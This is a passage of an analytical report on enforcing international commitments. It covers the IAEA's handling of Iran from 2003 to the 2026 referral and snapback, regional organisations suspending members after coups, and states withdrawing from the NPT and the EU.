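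The new government denied any military purpose and said that all nuclear material in the country was now under safeguards. It had an interest in distancing itself from Assad, as Romania's new government had in distancing itself from its predecessor in 1992. In *Syria*, an article for the state news agency, Jairoudieh (2026) presented the report as progress in resolving problems left by "the ousted regime".

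## Iran from the 2003 investigation to the 2026 referral

The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and again in June 2025, and both times it later reported the case to the UN Security Council. Between the two findings, Iran came under UN sanctions, accepted a deal that lifted them, and began to exceed the deal's limits after the United States pulled out. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the second finding. Inspectors have since been unable to account for a quantity of highly enriched uranium large enough to make about ten bombs.

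### The first finding and referral

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a few percent for most reactor fuel or about 90% for a bomb. Building the plant in secret probably did not break Iran's safeguards agreement, because Iran still followed the old 180-day rule for submitting designs. But the inspectors who visited in February 2003 wanted to know how Iran had tested its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran eventually admitted that it had tested some with uranium it imported from China in 1991 and never reported.

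In November 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the Board that Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and had repeatedly failed to declare material and facilities, though he had no evidence so far of a weapons programme. The Board deplored the breaches but did not find Iran in noncompliance. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, and they did not want to lose either commitment.

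Iran restarted a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The resolution cited the breaches in ElBaradei's 2003 report, so the Board had held back for almost two years because of diplomacy rather than a lack of evidence. Iran resumed enrichment work in January 2006, and on 4 February the Board referred the case to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Russia and China had abstained in September but voted for the referral.

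### Nine years from the referral to a deal

In July 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and the Council adopted four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. The sanctions banned nuclear and missile supplies, froze the assets of people and companies involved, and eventually stopped sales of most heavy weapons. Russia and China weakened the drafts, then voted for all four rounds.

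Iran's enrichment programme grew from a test unit of 164 centrifuges in early 2006 to about 19,000 installed machines by late 2013. Iran also built a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which it disclosed to the IAEA only in September 2009, apparently after realising that Western governments knew about it.

From 2012, American and European restrictions on oil and banking hurt Iran's economy far more than the UN measures did, although the UN resolutions made it easier for other countries to go along with those restrictions. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Iran agreed to enrich uranium only to 3.67%, keep a small stockpile and apply the Additional Protocol, and in return the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. The deal came about partly because of sanctions and partly because the United States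 had dropped its earlier demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether.

The IAEA regularly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits until the United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Under the external incentives model, Iran had lost most of the reward for complying, but complying would still have required it to limit its nuclear programme.

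### How snapback got around the veto

Once UN sanctions were lifted under the 2015 deal, Russia or China could have vetoed any Western attempt to restore them. Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the deal, therefore included a procedure known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

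A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to prevent their return. Britain, for example, could send the notification and then veto the resolution that would have preserved Iran's relief. Russia could not block the sanctions with its veto because it needed that resolution to pass. The reversed vote proposed for Montenegro works on the same principle, but opponents there could still defeat a measure with a qualified majority, whereas one permanent member could start and complete snapback alone. The snapback power was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

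The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council did not act on the notification. Although restoring sanctions required no vote, other governments still had to accept that the state sending the notification was entitled to send it.

Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, sent their notification on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections, but the three governments did not consider this enough. A Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto.

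The sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. They froze Iranian assets abroad, halted arms deals and penalised work on ballistic missiles, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Russia and China refused to recognise them, arguing that the three European governments had themselves broken the deal by failing to deliver its economic benefits, and had skipped its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020.

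Russia also maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025 and ended the Council's consideration of the whole subject, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports. This argument works only if the September snapback was invalid, because the resolution does not expire if snapback has already restored the sanctions. The Europeans have the better case on the text, which makes snapback depend on what the notifying state believes. China's complaint is partly about fairness. In a UN debate covered by Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), its representative blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal and on two rounds of strikes against Iran during negotiations.

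### The second finding and the strikes

The second case began with traces of uranium that inspectors found from 2019 onwards at places Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. A resolution by the IAEA (2025) lists five earlier resolutions, from June 2020 to November 2024, in which the agency's Board pressed Iran to cooperate.

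On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. The Board based its finding on Iran's failure to explain the traces and did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said a few days later that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

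Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant and an increase in production (UN Geneva, 2025). It declared a plant at Isfahan to the IAEA the same day, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began its bombing campaign that morning. The inspectors have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

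The United States joined the attack on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA until it received guarantees that its facilities and scientists would be safe. It later let inspectors return to undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power plant, but not to the bombed ones.

Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency's "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, is 25 kg, so the stockpile was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. According to Murphy (2026), *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site but has not been able to check.

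### Fifteen months from finding to referral

When it adopted the June 2025 resolution, the Board gave Iran more time by putting off sending the case to the Security Council, and it did so again that September, according to a statement to the Board published by the UK government (2026).

In November 2025 the Board demanded information about the uranium and full compliance with the safeguards agreement. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that Iran then cancelled the Cairo agreement on resuming inspections. A new war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. The IAEA's June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, stated that Iran could not suspend its agreement unilaterally, but did not specify when the Board would report the case.

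A week later, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), which seemed to offer a way out. Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said this could happen only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). No final deal followed, and on 9 September 2026 the Board voted for the referral.

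| Date | Board decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of noncompliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Referral | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finding of noncompliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demand for information and compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated demand | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Referral | 23 | 3 | 8 |

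The referral came 454 days after 12 June 2025, or just under 15 months, compared with 133 days in 2005–06. The Board's membership changes each autumn, so the same 35 states took part in the last three votes in the table. Over those ten months, a net four of them moved from abstaining to voting in favour. The delay may have helped win them over, though Iran's continued refusal of access and the war could also explain the change.

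The United States and the three European governments argued that the Board was completing a duty. The statement published by the UK government called reporting a finding "a mandatory obligation" under the IAEA Statute, which the Board had only deferred. The Statute's wording supports this reading well, as the previous section explained. But the same governments had for more than a year used the timing of the report to pressure Iran, which is hard to reconcile with a duty that leaves no choice.

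Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The legal objection is weak, because the Board had made its finding by a valid vote and the Statute provides for a report. The concern about politicisation is more plausible, given how leniently the Board had treated South Korea and Egypt. Gauquelin and Zappei's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told state television that the resolution had passed under pressure from the United States and its allies.

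### What the Security Council did next

A referral usually matters because it can lead to sanctions. This time, the UN sanctions that the Council adopted after the 2006 referral had already returned through snapback almost a year earlier, and Russia and China could veto any new measures. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Gauquelin and Zappei that the referral was "an exercise in futility".

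Russia and China could also obstruct the old sanctions. The Security Council committee meant to oversee them works by consensus. The day after the referral, the two countries again rejected the committee's legitimacy and effectively stopped its work, according to Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The committee should have had a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the Council's members never approved the candidates. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate for a year, although 11 of the 15 members supported it.

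Snapback had restored the sanctions without a vote, but the bodies meant to enforce them still needed Russia and China to cooperate. The United States said the two countries wanted to suppress reports of their own dealings with Iran. AP reported that one alternative was a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of the North Korean sanctions in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence, but Russia and China would have no duty to help it.

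The Council met on 27 October to discuss the referral. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi urged Iran to grant access without further delay. Russia rejected the meeting's legality, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026).

### What enforcement cost the inspectors

Iran often answered pressure from the Board by reducing inspections or expanding enrichment.

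| Board decision | What Iran did in response |
|---|---|
| February 2006, referral | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol |
| June 2022, demand for cooperation | Removed 27 IAEA cameras |
| November 2022, demand for cooperation | Began enriching uranium to 60% at Fordow |
| November 2024, demand for cooperation | Started up more advanced centrifuges |
| June 2025, finding | Announced a new enrichment plant |
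| November 2025, demand for information and compliance | Cancelled the agreement on resuming inspections |

Iran may have wanted to take some of these steps anyway and used the resolutions as an excuse. Even so, the Board could expect to know less about the programme after each vote. Threatening snapback worked better than using it. Iran signed the Cairo agreement on inspections while the deadline was running, but had less reason to carry it out once the sanctions had returned.

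Before the September 2026 vote Iran threatened to retaliate, though its first response afterwards did not mention retaliation, according to Murphy. By then it had few inspections left to stop. (Some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT, which the section on withdrawal discusses.) In November Grossi told the Board that his inspectors had visited only Bushehr during the previous quarter (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency had been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although it aims to detect any loss within one month.

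Najafi told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" because of the strikes. In November he said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Western governments respond by citing Grossi, who says that no technical obstacle remains and that inspectors have long been ready to go.

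Damage to the sites cannot be the whole explanation. In September Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, offered to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran could provide access and was withholding it to gain leverage. Iran could also send the agency a written account of its uranium without letting inspectors in. Its fear of doing so is reasonable, because an honest account would reveal where the uranium is, and Israel and the United States might attack that site. The IAEA treats its reports on Iran as confidential, but Reuters saw the November report on the day the agency sent it to member states.

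### Whether force discourages cooperation

Other governments could draw the same conclusion as Iran. If air strikes may follow a finding of noncompliance, a government under suspicion has a reason to declare fewer sites and less material, or to avoid inspections. It can also compare Iran with North Korea, which left the NPT and tested nuclear weapons without anyone bombing its nuclear sites. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and its government fell in 2011 to rebels with NATO air support.

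Defenders of the strikes can reply that Iran had already obstructed inspectors for six years, and that the bombs shut down enrichment plants after two decades of resolutions had failed to. The attacks might also deter other governments from starting secret programmes. The finding did not cause the strikes on its own. It did not authorise force, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the Board voted.

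It is too early to know how other states will react. Governments with nothing to hide will probably keep admitting inspectors, as Syria's new leaders did in 2026, so any damage to inspections would come from the few states that inspectors most need to see. In Iran, the strikes reduced the capacity to enrich uranium but also ended checks on the uranium already enriched. How far the strikes set back a possible bomb depends partly on how much of that uranium survived.

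## Suspension from regional organisations after coups and constitutional breaches

The African Union (AU) suspended Gabon on 31 August 2023, one day after soldiers overthrew its president. By comparison, ministers in the EU Council have never voted on the Article 7 case against Hungary, and the IAEA's Board waited 15 months after its 2025 finding against Iran before reporting it to the Security Council. The AU has a democracy clause, a rule that lets an organisation suspend a member whose constitutional order has broken down, and nobody could dispute that a coup had taken place. Regional organisations in Africa and the Americas have used such clauses many times, mostly against weak states after coups and rarely against elected governments that gradually removed checks on their own power.

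### What four democracy clauses provide

| Organisation and text | Trigger | Who decides | Majority | What the state loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union, charter of 2007 | Any of five "unconstitutional changes of government" | Peace and Security Council, with 15 member states | Consensus, or two thirds if that fails | Participation in AU activities |
| ECOWAS, the West African bloc, protocol of 2001 | An abrupt end to democracy, or massive human rights violations | Heads of state | Not set in the protocol; usually consensus | Its place in decision-making bodies, or something milder |
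| Organization of American States, charter of 2001 | An unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order | General Assembly | Two thirds of all members | Participation in the organisation |
| Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, Ushuaia Protocol of 1998 | A breakdown of the democratic order | The other members | Consensus without the accused state | Anything from its seat at meetings to its trade rights |

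The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* sets out five grounds for suspension: a coup against an elected government, a takeover by mercenaries, a takeover by rebels, a losing government's refusal to hand over power, and a change to the constitution or laws that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". If diplomacy fails, the Peace and Security Council must suspend the state immediately. The people behind the takeover may not stand in the elections that restore democracy. *Between Robust Norms and Centrifugal Realities* (Okafor and Nwajiaku, 2025) reports that only 34 of the AU's 55 members have ratified the charter. But the AU's founding treaty, which binds all 55, also excludes governments that take power unconstitutionally.

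ECOWAS can start with steps milder than suspension, such as refusing to hold meetings in the country. Okafor and Nwajiaku explain that a separate protocol also allows it to use force to restore an elected government. It sent troops into The Gambia in 2017, after the president lost an election and refused to leave office.

Under the charter of the Organization of American States (OAS), lifting a suspension takes the same two-thirds vote as imposing one. A suspended state therefore needs the other members' consent to return, which gives the organisation back some of the leverage it lost when the state joined. In Mercosur, which has few members, a single ally can block a suspension, as it can under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union.

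An organisation does not need a democracy clause to suspend a member. The law of treaties lets the other parties suspend a treaty for a state in serious breach, if they all agree. *The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014) searched the charters of 229 international organisations and found suspension rules in 77 of them. Only 18 combined such a rule with a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and only five of those 18 had suspended a state for breaking that commitment. Other organisations had suspended members over coups or repression with neither a suspension rule nor such a commitment in their charters, so members' willingness to act seems to matter more than the wording of the charter.

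### Honduras, Paraguay and Venezuela

On 28 June 2009 Honduran soldiers took President Manuel Zelaya from his home and flew him to Costa Rica. The Organization of American States (OAS) suspended Honduras on 4 July, with no votes against. The interim government had already renounced the organisation's charter, and it refused to let Zelaya return to office. It held the presidential election due that November, and the winner, Porfirio Lobo, took over in January 2010. The OAS readmitted Honduras in June 2011, after Lobo had agreed to let Zelaya come home. Honduras had an elected president again, but the people who removed Zelaya had succeeded in keeping him from finishing his term.

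Paraguay's Senate removed President Fernando Lugo on 22 June 2012, a day after the lower house impeached him. His lawyers had two hours to present a defence. Paraguay's constitution allowed impeachment for poor performance, but the other Mercosur members regarded the hasty trial as a breakdown of the democratic order. On 29 June they suspended Paraguay from their meetings but did not restrict its trade. The suspension ended in August 2013, when a newly elected president took office.

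At the same summit, the remaining members agreed to admit Venezuela, which Paraguay's Senate had been blocking for years. Their concern about Lugo's removal may have been sincere, but suspending Paraguay also removed its veto over Venezuela's entry. The OAS considered the same events and did not suspend Paraguay. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, by Grundsfeld, examines why overlapping organisations treat the same state differently.

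As a condition of entry, Venezuela had four years to adopt Mercosur's rules. In December 2016 the other members suspended it because its law still lacked some of them, including rules on trade and human rights. In August 2017 they suspended it again, under the Ushuaia Protocol, after President Nicolás Maduro's government had installed a constituent assembly that took over the powers of the opposition-controlled parliament. The second suspension changed little in practice because Venezuela had already lost its seat. It made restoring democracy a condition of return, but Maduro was still in power eight years later.

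In June 2018 the Organization of American States (OAS) passed a resolution that could have led to Venezuela's suspension. It received 19 votes, but suspending the country would have required 24.

### Coups in Africa since 2020

West Africa had at least five successful coups in four countries between 2020 and 2023, by Okafor and Nwajiaku's count. The AU suspended all four: Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger. Burkina Faso was already suspended when its second coup took place.

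| State | Coup | AU suspension | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020 | August 2020 | The AU lifted the suspension in October 2020 |
| Mali | May 2021 | June 2021 | The junta postponed elections and stayed in power |
| Burkina Faso | January 2022 | January 2022 | Other officers staged a second coup in September 2022 |
| Niger | July 2023 | August 2023 | The junta ignored an ECOWAS ultimatum |
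| Gabon | August 2023 | August 2023 | The coup leader won an election; the AU lifted the suspension in April 2025 |

The AU readmitted Mali less than two months after the first coup, once the officers had installed a transitional government under a nominally civilian president. Seven months later the same officers removed him. In January 2022, after the junta had postponed the promised elections, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali and froze the country's assets at the regional central bank. It lifted those sanctions that July in return for a new election timetable, which the junta also failed to keep. In 2025 the junta gave its leader, Assimi Goïta, a renewable five-year term without an election.

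ECOWAS was tougher on Niger, giving the soldiers who had overthrown President Mohamed Bazoum a week to restore him and threatening to use force if they did not. It sent no troops when the deadline passed, which made any later threat harder to believe. Although ECOWAS later withdrew most of its harshest measures, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all left in January 2025.

Gabon returned sooner, but the AU set aside its own rules to readmit it. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who had led the coup, won the presidential election of April 2025 with more than 90% of the vote, and the AU lifted the suspension that month. The charter bars coup leaders from standing in such elections, so he should have been ineligible. The AU had done much the same with Egypt, suspending it in July 2013 and readmitting it in June 2014, after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general behind the coup, had become president. In December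 2025 Guinea's coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, also won an election.

The AU has a practical reason to accept such results. If it refused, it could have a growing number of suspended members and no way to bring them back, and their citizens would hardly benefit. But an officer planning a coup can conclude that suspension lasts only until he wins an election he organises himself. Two more coups followed soon after Gabon's readmission, and the AU suspended both states within days, Madagascar in October 2025 and Guinea-Bissau that November.

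### Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe

Expulsion is much rarer than suspension. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, expelled Russia in March 2022 for invading Ukraine, rather than for a coup or a change in Russia's constitution.

The Council of Europe had tried a lighter sanction before. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegates' votes. Russia boycotted the assembly and in 2017 stopped paying its contributions to the Council. The assembly restored the delegation's rights in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea.

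On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the member governments of the Council of Europe suspended Russia's right to be represented in the organisation. Russia announced on 15 March that it was leaving. Under the Council's rules, it would have remained a member until the end of the year, so the governments ended its membership on 16 March. They needed only a two-thirds majority to do so.

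Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe mainly harmed Russians who had complaints against their own government. Members of the Council must accept the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and about a quarter of the cases pending there at the end of 2021 were against Russia. The Court can no longer hear complaints about Russia's actions after 16 September 2022. Russia had often ignored the Court's rulings or merely paid the compensation, so the loss was smaller than in a state that complied. Even so, expulsion removed the organisation's remaining legal means of constraining Russia, whereas a suspended state normally keeps its obligations.

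### Which states organisations suspend

In Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that organisations suspended members 101 times between 1939 and 2022. Almost 70% of these suspensions followed political backsliding, such as a coup, serious election irregularities or a large fall in democracy or human rights. Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, peaked in 2013 and then declined. These figures come from the most complete data, a list of departures from 534 organisations since 1914. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) explains that they built the list mainly by searching a large news database and then checking archives and other sources.

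These totals depend on definitions. Grundsfeld counts 96 suspensions by regional organisations alone between 1990 and 2022, nearly as many as the other list has for all organisations over eight decades. On either count, suspensions are rare compared with coups, rigged elections and crackdowns over the same period.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2019) compared suspensions with charter commitments from 1980 to 2010 to find out which backsliding states organisations punish. Members tended to shield geopolitically important states, especially those with large oil reserves. Suspensions were also less likely where the voting rules or the size of the organisation gave more governments a chance to block them. Their later work adds that economically powerful states and allies of regional powers are also less likely to be suspended. An earlier version of the research, which covered 1980 to 2007, found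 that organisations were more likely to suspend states they had suspended before. It found no statistically significant evidence that American allies escaped suspension more often.

Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished?*, reports great variation in how regional organisations respond to violations, even in democratic regions. Okafor and Nwajiaku name Egypt, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire among the strong states that have tended to avoid accountability in Africa. But the AU did suspend Egypt for almost a year, so Chad is a better example. In April 2021, after President Idriss Déby's death, a military council led by his son took power and set the constitution aside. The AU did not suspend Chad, whose army was fighting jihadist groups across the region.

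### How suspensions end

Almost 80% of suspended states eventually return to the organisation, compared with half of those that leave voluntarily, according to Good Authority. That figure is a poor measure of success because organisations sometimes readmit states that have not made all the requested changes, and suspension or withdrawal alone rarely leads to deep reform.

A study of suspensions that ended between 1990 and 2024, covering 70 regional organisations, sorts the outcomes into compliance by the state, capitulation by the organisation and a draw. According to Freie Universität Berlin's summary, *New Article by Lukas Grundsfeld* (2026), states complied when the organisation was united, the state was vulnerable to its pressure and the members saw the violation as severe. Capitulation was more likely when the organisation was divided and had little power over the state. Honduras looks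 like a draw, since it got an elected president but not the one the OAS had demanded. Gabon is closer to capitulation if the ban on coup leaders is part of what the AU was defending.

Suspension seems to harm a state. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that after a state withdraws or is suspended from an organisation, firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade it, other countries are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. It is hard to say how much of this is due to suspension itself, because a coup would frighten investors anyway and organisations tend to suspend states after the worst events.

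These penalties are small compared with what a junta would lose by complying. In the external incentives model, D is the loss from complying. For an officer who has seized power, it includes giving up the presidency and perhaps going to prison, which is far worse than losing a seat at AU meetings. The chance of a sanction, p, is high after a coup in most of Africa, but the sanction itself, S, is usually too small to reverse the coup.

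### Why gradual erosion seldom leads to suspension

A coup has a known date and identifiable perpetrators. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) argue that this gives other members a clear occasion to act together, when quick pressure might still stop the change from becoming permanent. Flawed elections or human rights abuses that continue for years provide no such occasion and come to seem normal.

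The OAS charter distinguishes an "interruption" of the democratic order from an "alteration" of the constitutional regime that seriously impairs democracy. Under Article 19, both are obstacles to taking part in the organisation. But the article on suspension mentions only interruptions, while the article on alterations provides for a collective assessment, diplomacy and whatever decisions the members think appropriate. A government that gradually packs its courts through legislation could therefore argue that its actions are only an alteration.

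On paper the AU's rules are stricter, because the fifth trigger covers constitutional changes that are legal in form. In practice the AU applies them differently, as Guinea shows. In 2020 President Alpha Condé introduced a new constitution that let him run for a third term, which he won, and neither the AU nor ECOWAS suspended Guinea. When soldiers overthrew him in September 2021, both organisations suspended the country within a week. Okafor and Nwajiaku make the same criticism over Côte d'Ivoire, where President Alassane Ouattara won a third term in 2020 after a constitutional change and met no meaningful response. They also note that the AU's definition is almost entirely procedural, so it does not cover a government that rigs an election and then gets compliant judges to confirm the result.

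*Presidential term limits and the African Union* calls such manoeuvres "undemocratic changes of the constitution" and argues that the AU should monitor them more actively. Some of the leaders who would have to approve stricter enforcement have benefited from these changes. In 2015 ECOWAS considered a regional ban on third terms but dropped the idea when The Gambia and Togo objected.

The suspensions of Paraguay and Venezuela show that a democracy clause can apply to more than military coups. But in both cases the other members could point to a single event, a hurried impeachment in Paraguay and the installation of a rival assembly in Venezuela. There was no such event in Hungary after 2010. Paraguay's suspension also shows the danger of a broader trigger, because the more judgement a clause requires, the more easily neighbours can suspend a government for their own reasons.

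### Whether uneven enforcement still deters coups

Okafor and Nwajiaku warn that double standards can make the rules less legitimate and therefore less effective. A junta in a poor country can tell its citizens that the AU punishes soldiers while tolerating presidents who stay for life. Many people in the Sahel evidently found that persuasive, since crowds celebrated the coups there.

The main defence of democracy clauses is that they can prevent coups even if members enforce them unevenly. Closa Montero, in *Credible Commitments and International Organisations*, explores the idea that governments accept these clauses to increase the penalty for moves against democracy at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of officers values power at 100, gives a coup a 50% chance of success and expects to lose 80 if it fails. The coup is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 to them. Now suppose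 that a successful coup leads to suspension and aid cuts half the time, and that the officers would lose 60 as a result. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 = 15, so the coup is no longer worthwhile. Once the officers are in power, however, even the full penalty of 60 is less than the 100 they would lose by stepping down.

A penalty too weak to reverse a coup may still prevent one, so the poor record of restoring ousted presidents does not settle whether suspension clauses deter coups. The small number of suspensions does not settle it either because, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note, organisations would seldom have to carry out the threat if it worked well.

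Evidence of deterrence is harder to find, because nobody can count the coups that officers decided against. Africa averaged about four coup attempts a year between 1960 and 2000 and about two a year over the next two decades. The timing is consistent with deterrence, since the AU's predecessor adopted its policy of excluding coup governments in 2000. But the end of the Cold War, the spread of competitive elections or growth in many economies could also explain the decline. The coups since 2020 suggest that whatever deterrent existed has weakened, at least in the Sahel, where each junta could see that the previous one had survived its suspension.

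Officers in weak states can still expect their country to be suspended after a coup, so they are deterred even when strong states are treated more leniently. Enforcing the rules against soldiers but not presidents does more damage. When members enforce a clause only against coups, an elected leader can more safely abolish term limits or take over the courts, because the clause discourages the army from intervening without discouraging the leader.

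## Withdrawal as a response to enforcement

North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025, after it suspended them for their coups. Hungary and Poland never tried to leave the EU, even while it withheld billions of euros from them. A government will leave rather than accept a penalty that is worse for it than leaving, so what a state would lose by leaving limits how severe any of the sanctions described so far can be.

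### How large a penalty a member will accept

In the first section's terms, a member leaves when a sanction (S) costs it more than losing membership (M) and any further harm from leaving (L):

S > M + L

This also limits which rules an organisation can enforce. A member that breaks a rule never has to lose more than M + L, because it can always leave. If the government would lose more than that by keeping the rule, no penalty will make it comply.

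Suppose two invented states would each lose 20 by keeping a certain reform, and the organisation is sure to impose a penalty of 40 on any member that drops it. The first state would lose 110 by leaving, as in the earlier example, so it keeps the reform. The second values membership at only 5 and would lose a further 10 by leaving. This total of 15 is less than the loss from either the reform or the penalty, so it leaves. Doubling the penalty would not change its decision. To keep it in, the organisation would have to make membership more valuable or leaving more painful.

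### The rules for leaving the NPT and the EU

Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" (quoted in Flatoff, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2026). The state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were. It does not need the Council's approval (DW, *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?*, 2026). Its nuclear safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as it belongs to the treaty, so leaving also ends inspections under that agreement.

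A member state can withdraw under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union without giving reasons. Its government notifies the European Council and negotiates the terms of departure. Membership ends when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, failing that, two years after the notice, unless all the governments agree to extend the talks. Britain, the only member to have used Article 50, gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020. A state that wants to rejoin must apply like any other candidate, which lets the remaining members use the prospect of membership as leverage again.

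The EU treaties contain no power to expel a member, so a government that can tolerate fines and frozen funds can stay as long as it likes.

### North Korea's two announcements

North Korea first announced that it was leaving the NPT on 12 March 1993, shortly before the IAEA's Board found it in noncompliance. It blamed military exercises by the United States and South Korea, and the IAEA's demand to inspect two suspected sites. The notice period gave the United States three months to negotiate. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it.

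In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium facilities and remain in the treaty in return for two power reactors, plus 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The deal in effect raised M, because North Korea had little to gain from the treaty itself but now received fuel on condition that it stayed.

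The arrangement broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

The treaty has no provision for suspending a notice. The better reading is probably that North Korea cancelled its first notice by remaining a party for almost ten years, and so owed the other parties another three months' notice. Flatoff calls the withdrawal illegal for lack of proper notice, and the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that other parties do not recognise it as valid under Article X. But a new notice given in January 2003 would have run out that April, so the timing objection only delays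 the withdrawal. Anyone who holds that North Korea is still bound has to argue either that it never gave valid notice or that a state cannot leave a treaty while breaking it, an exception Article X does not contain.

The other parties have avoided settling whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. At a treaty meeting in spring 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate in his custody. The Security Council discussed the withdrawal on 9 April 2003 but took no action. It demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal only after the nuclear test of October 2006.

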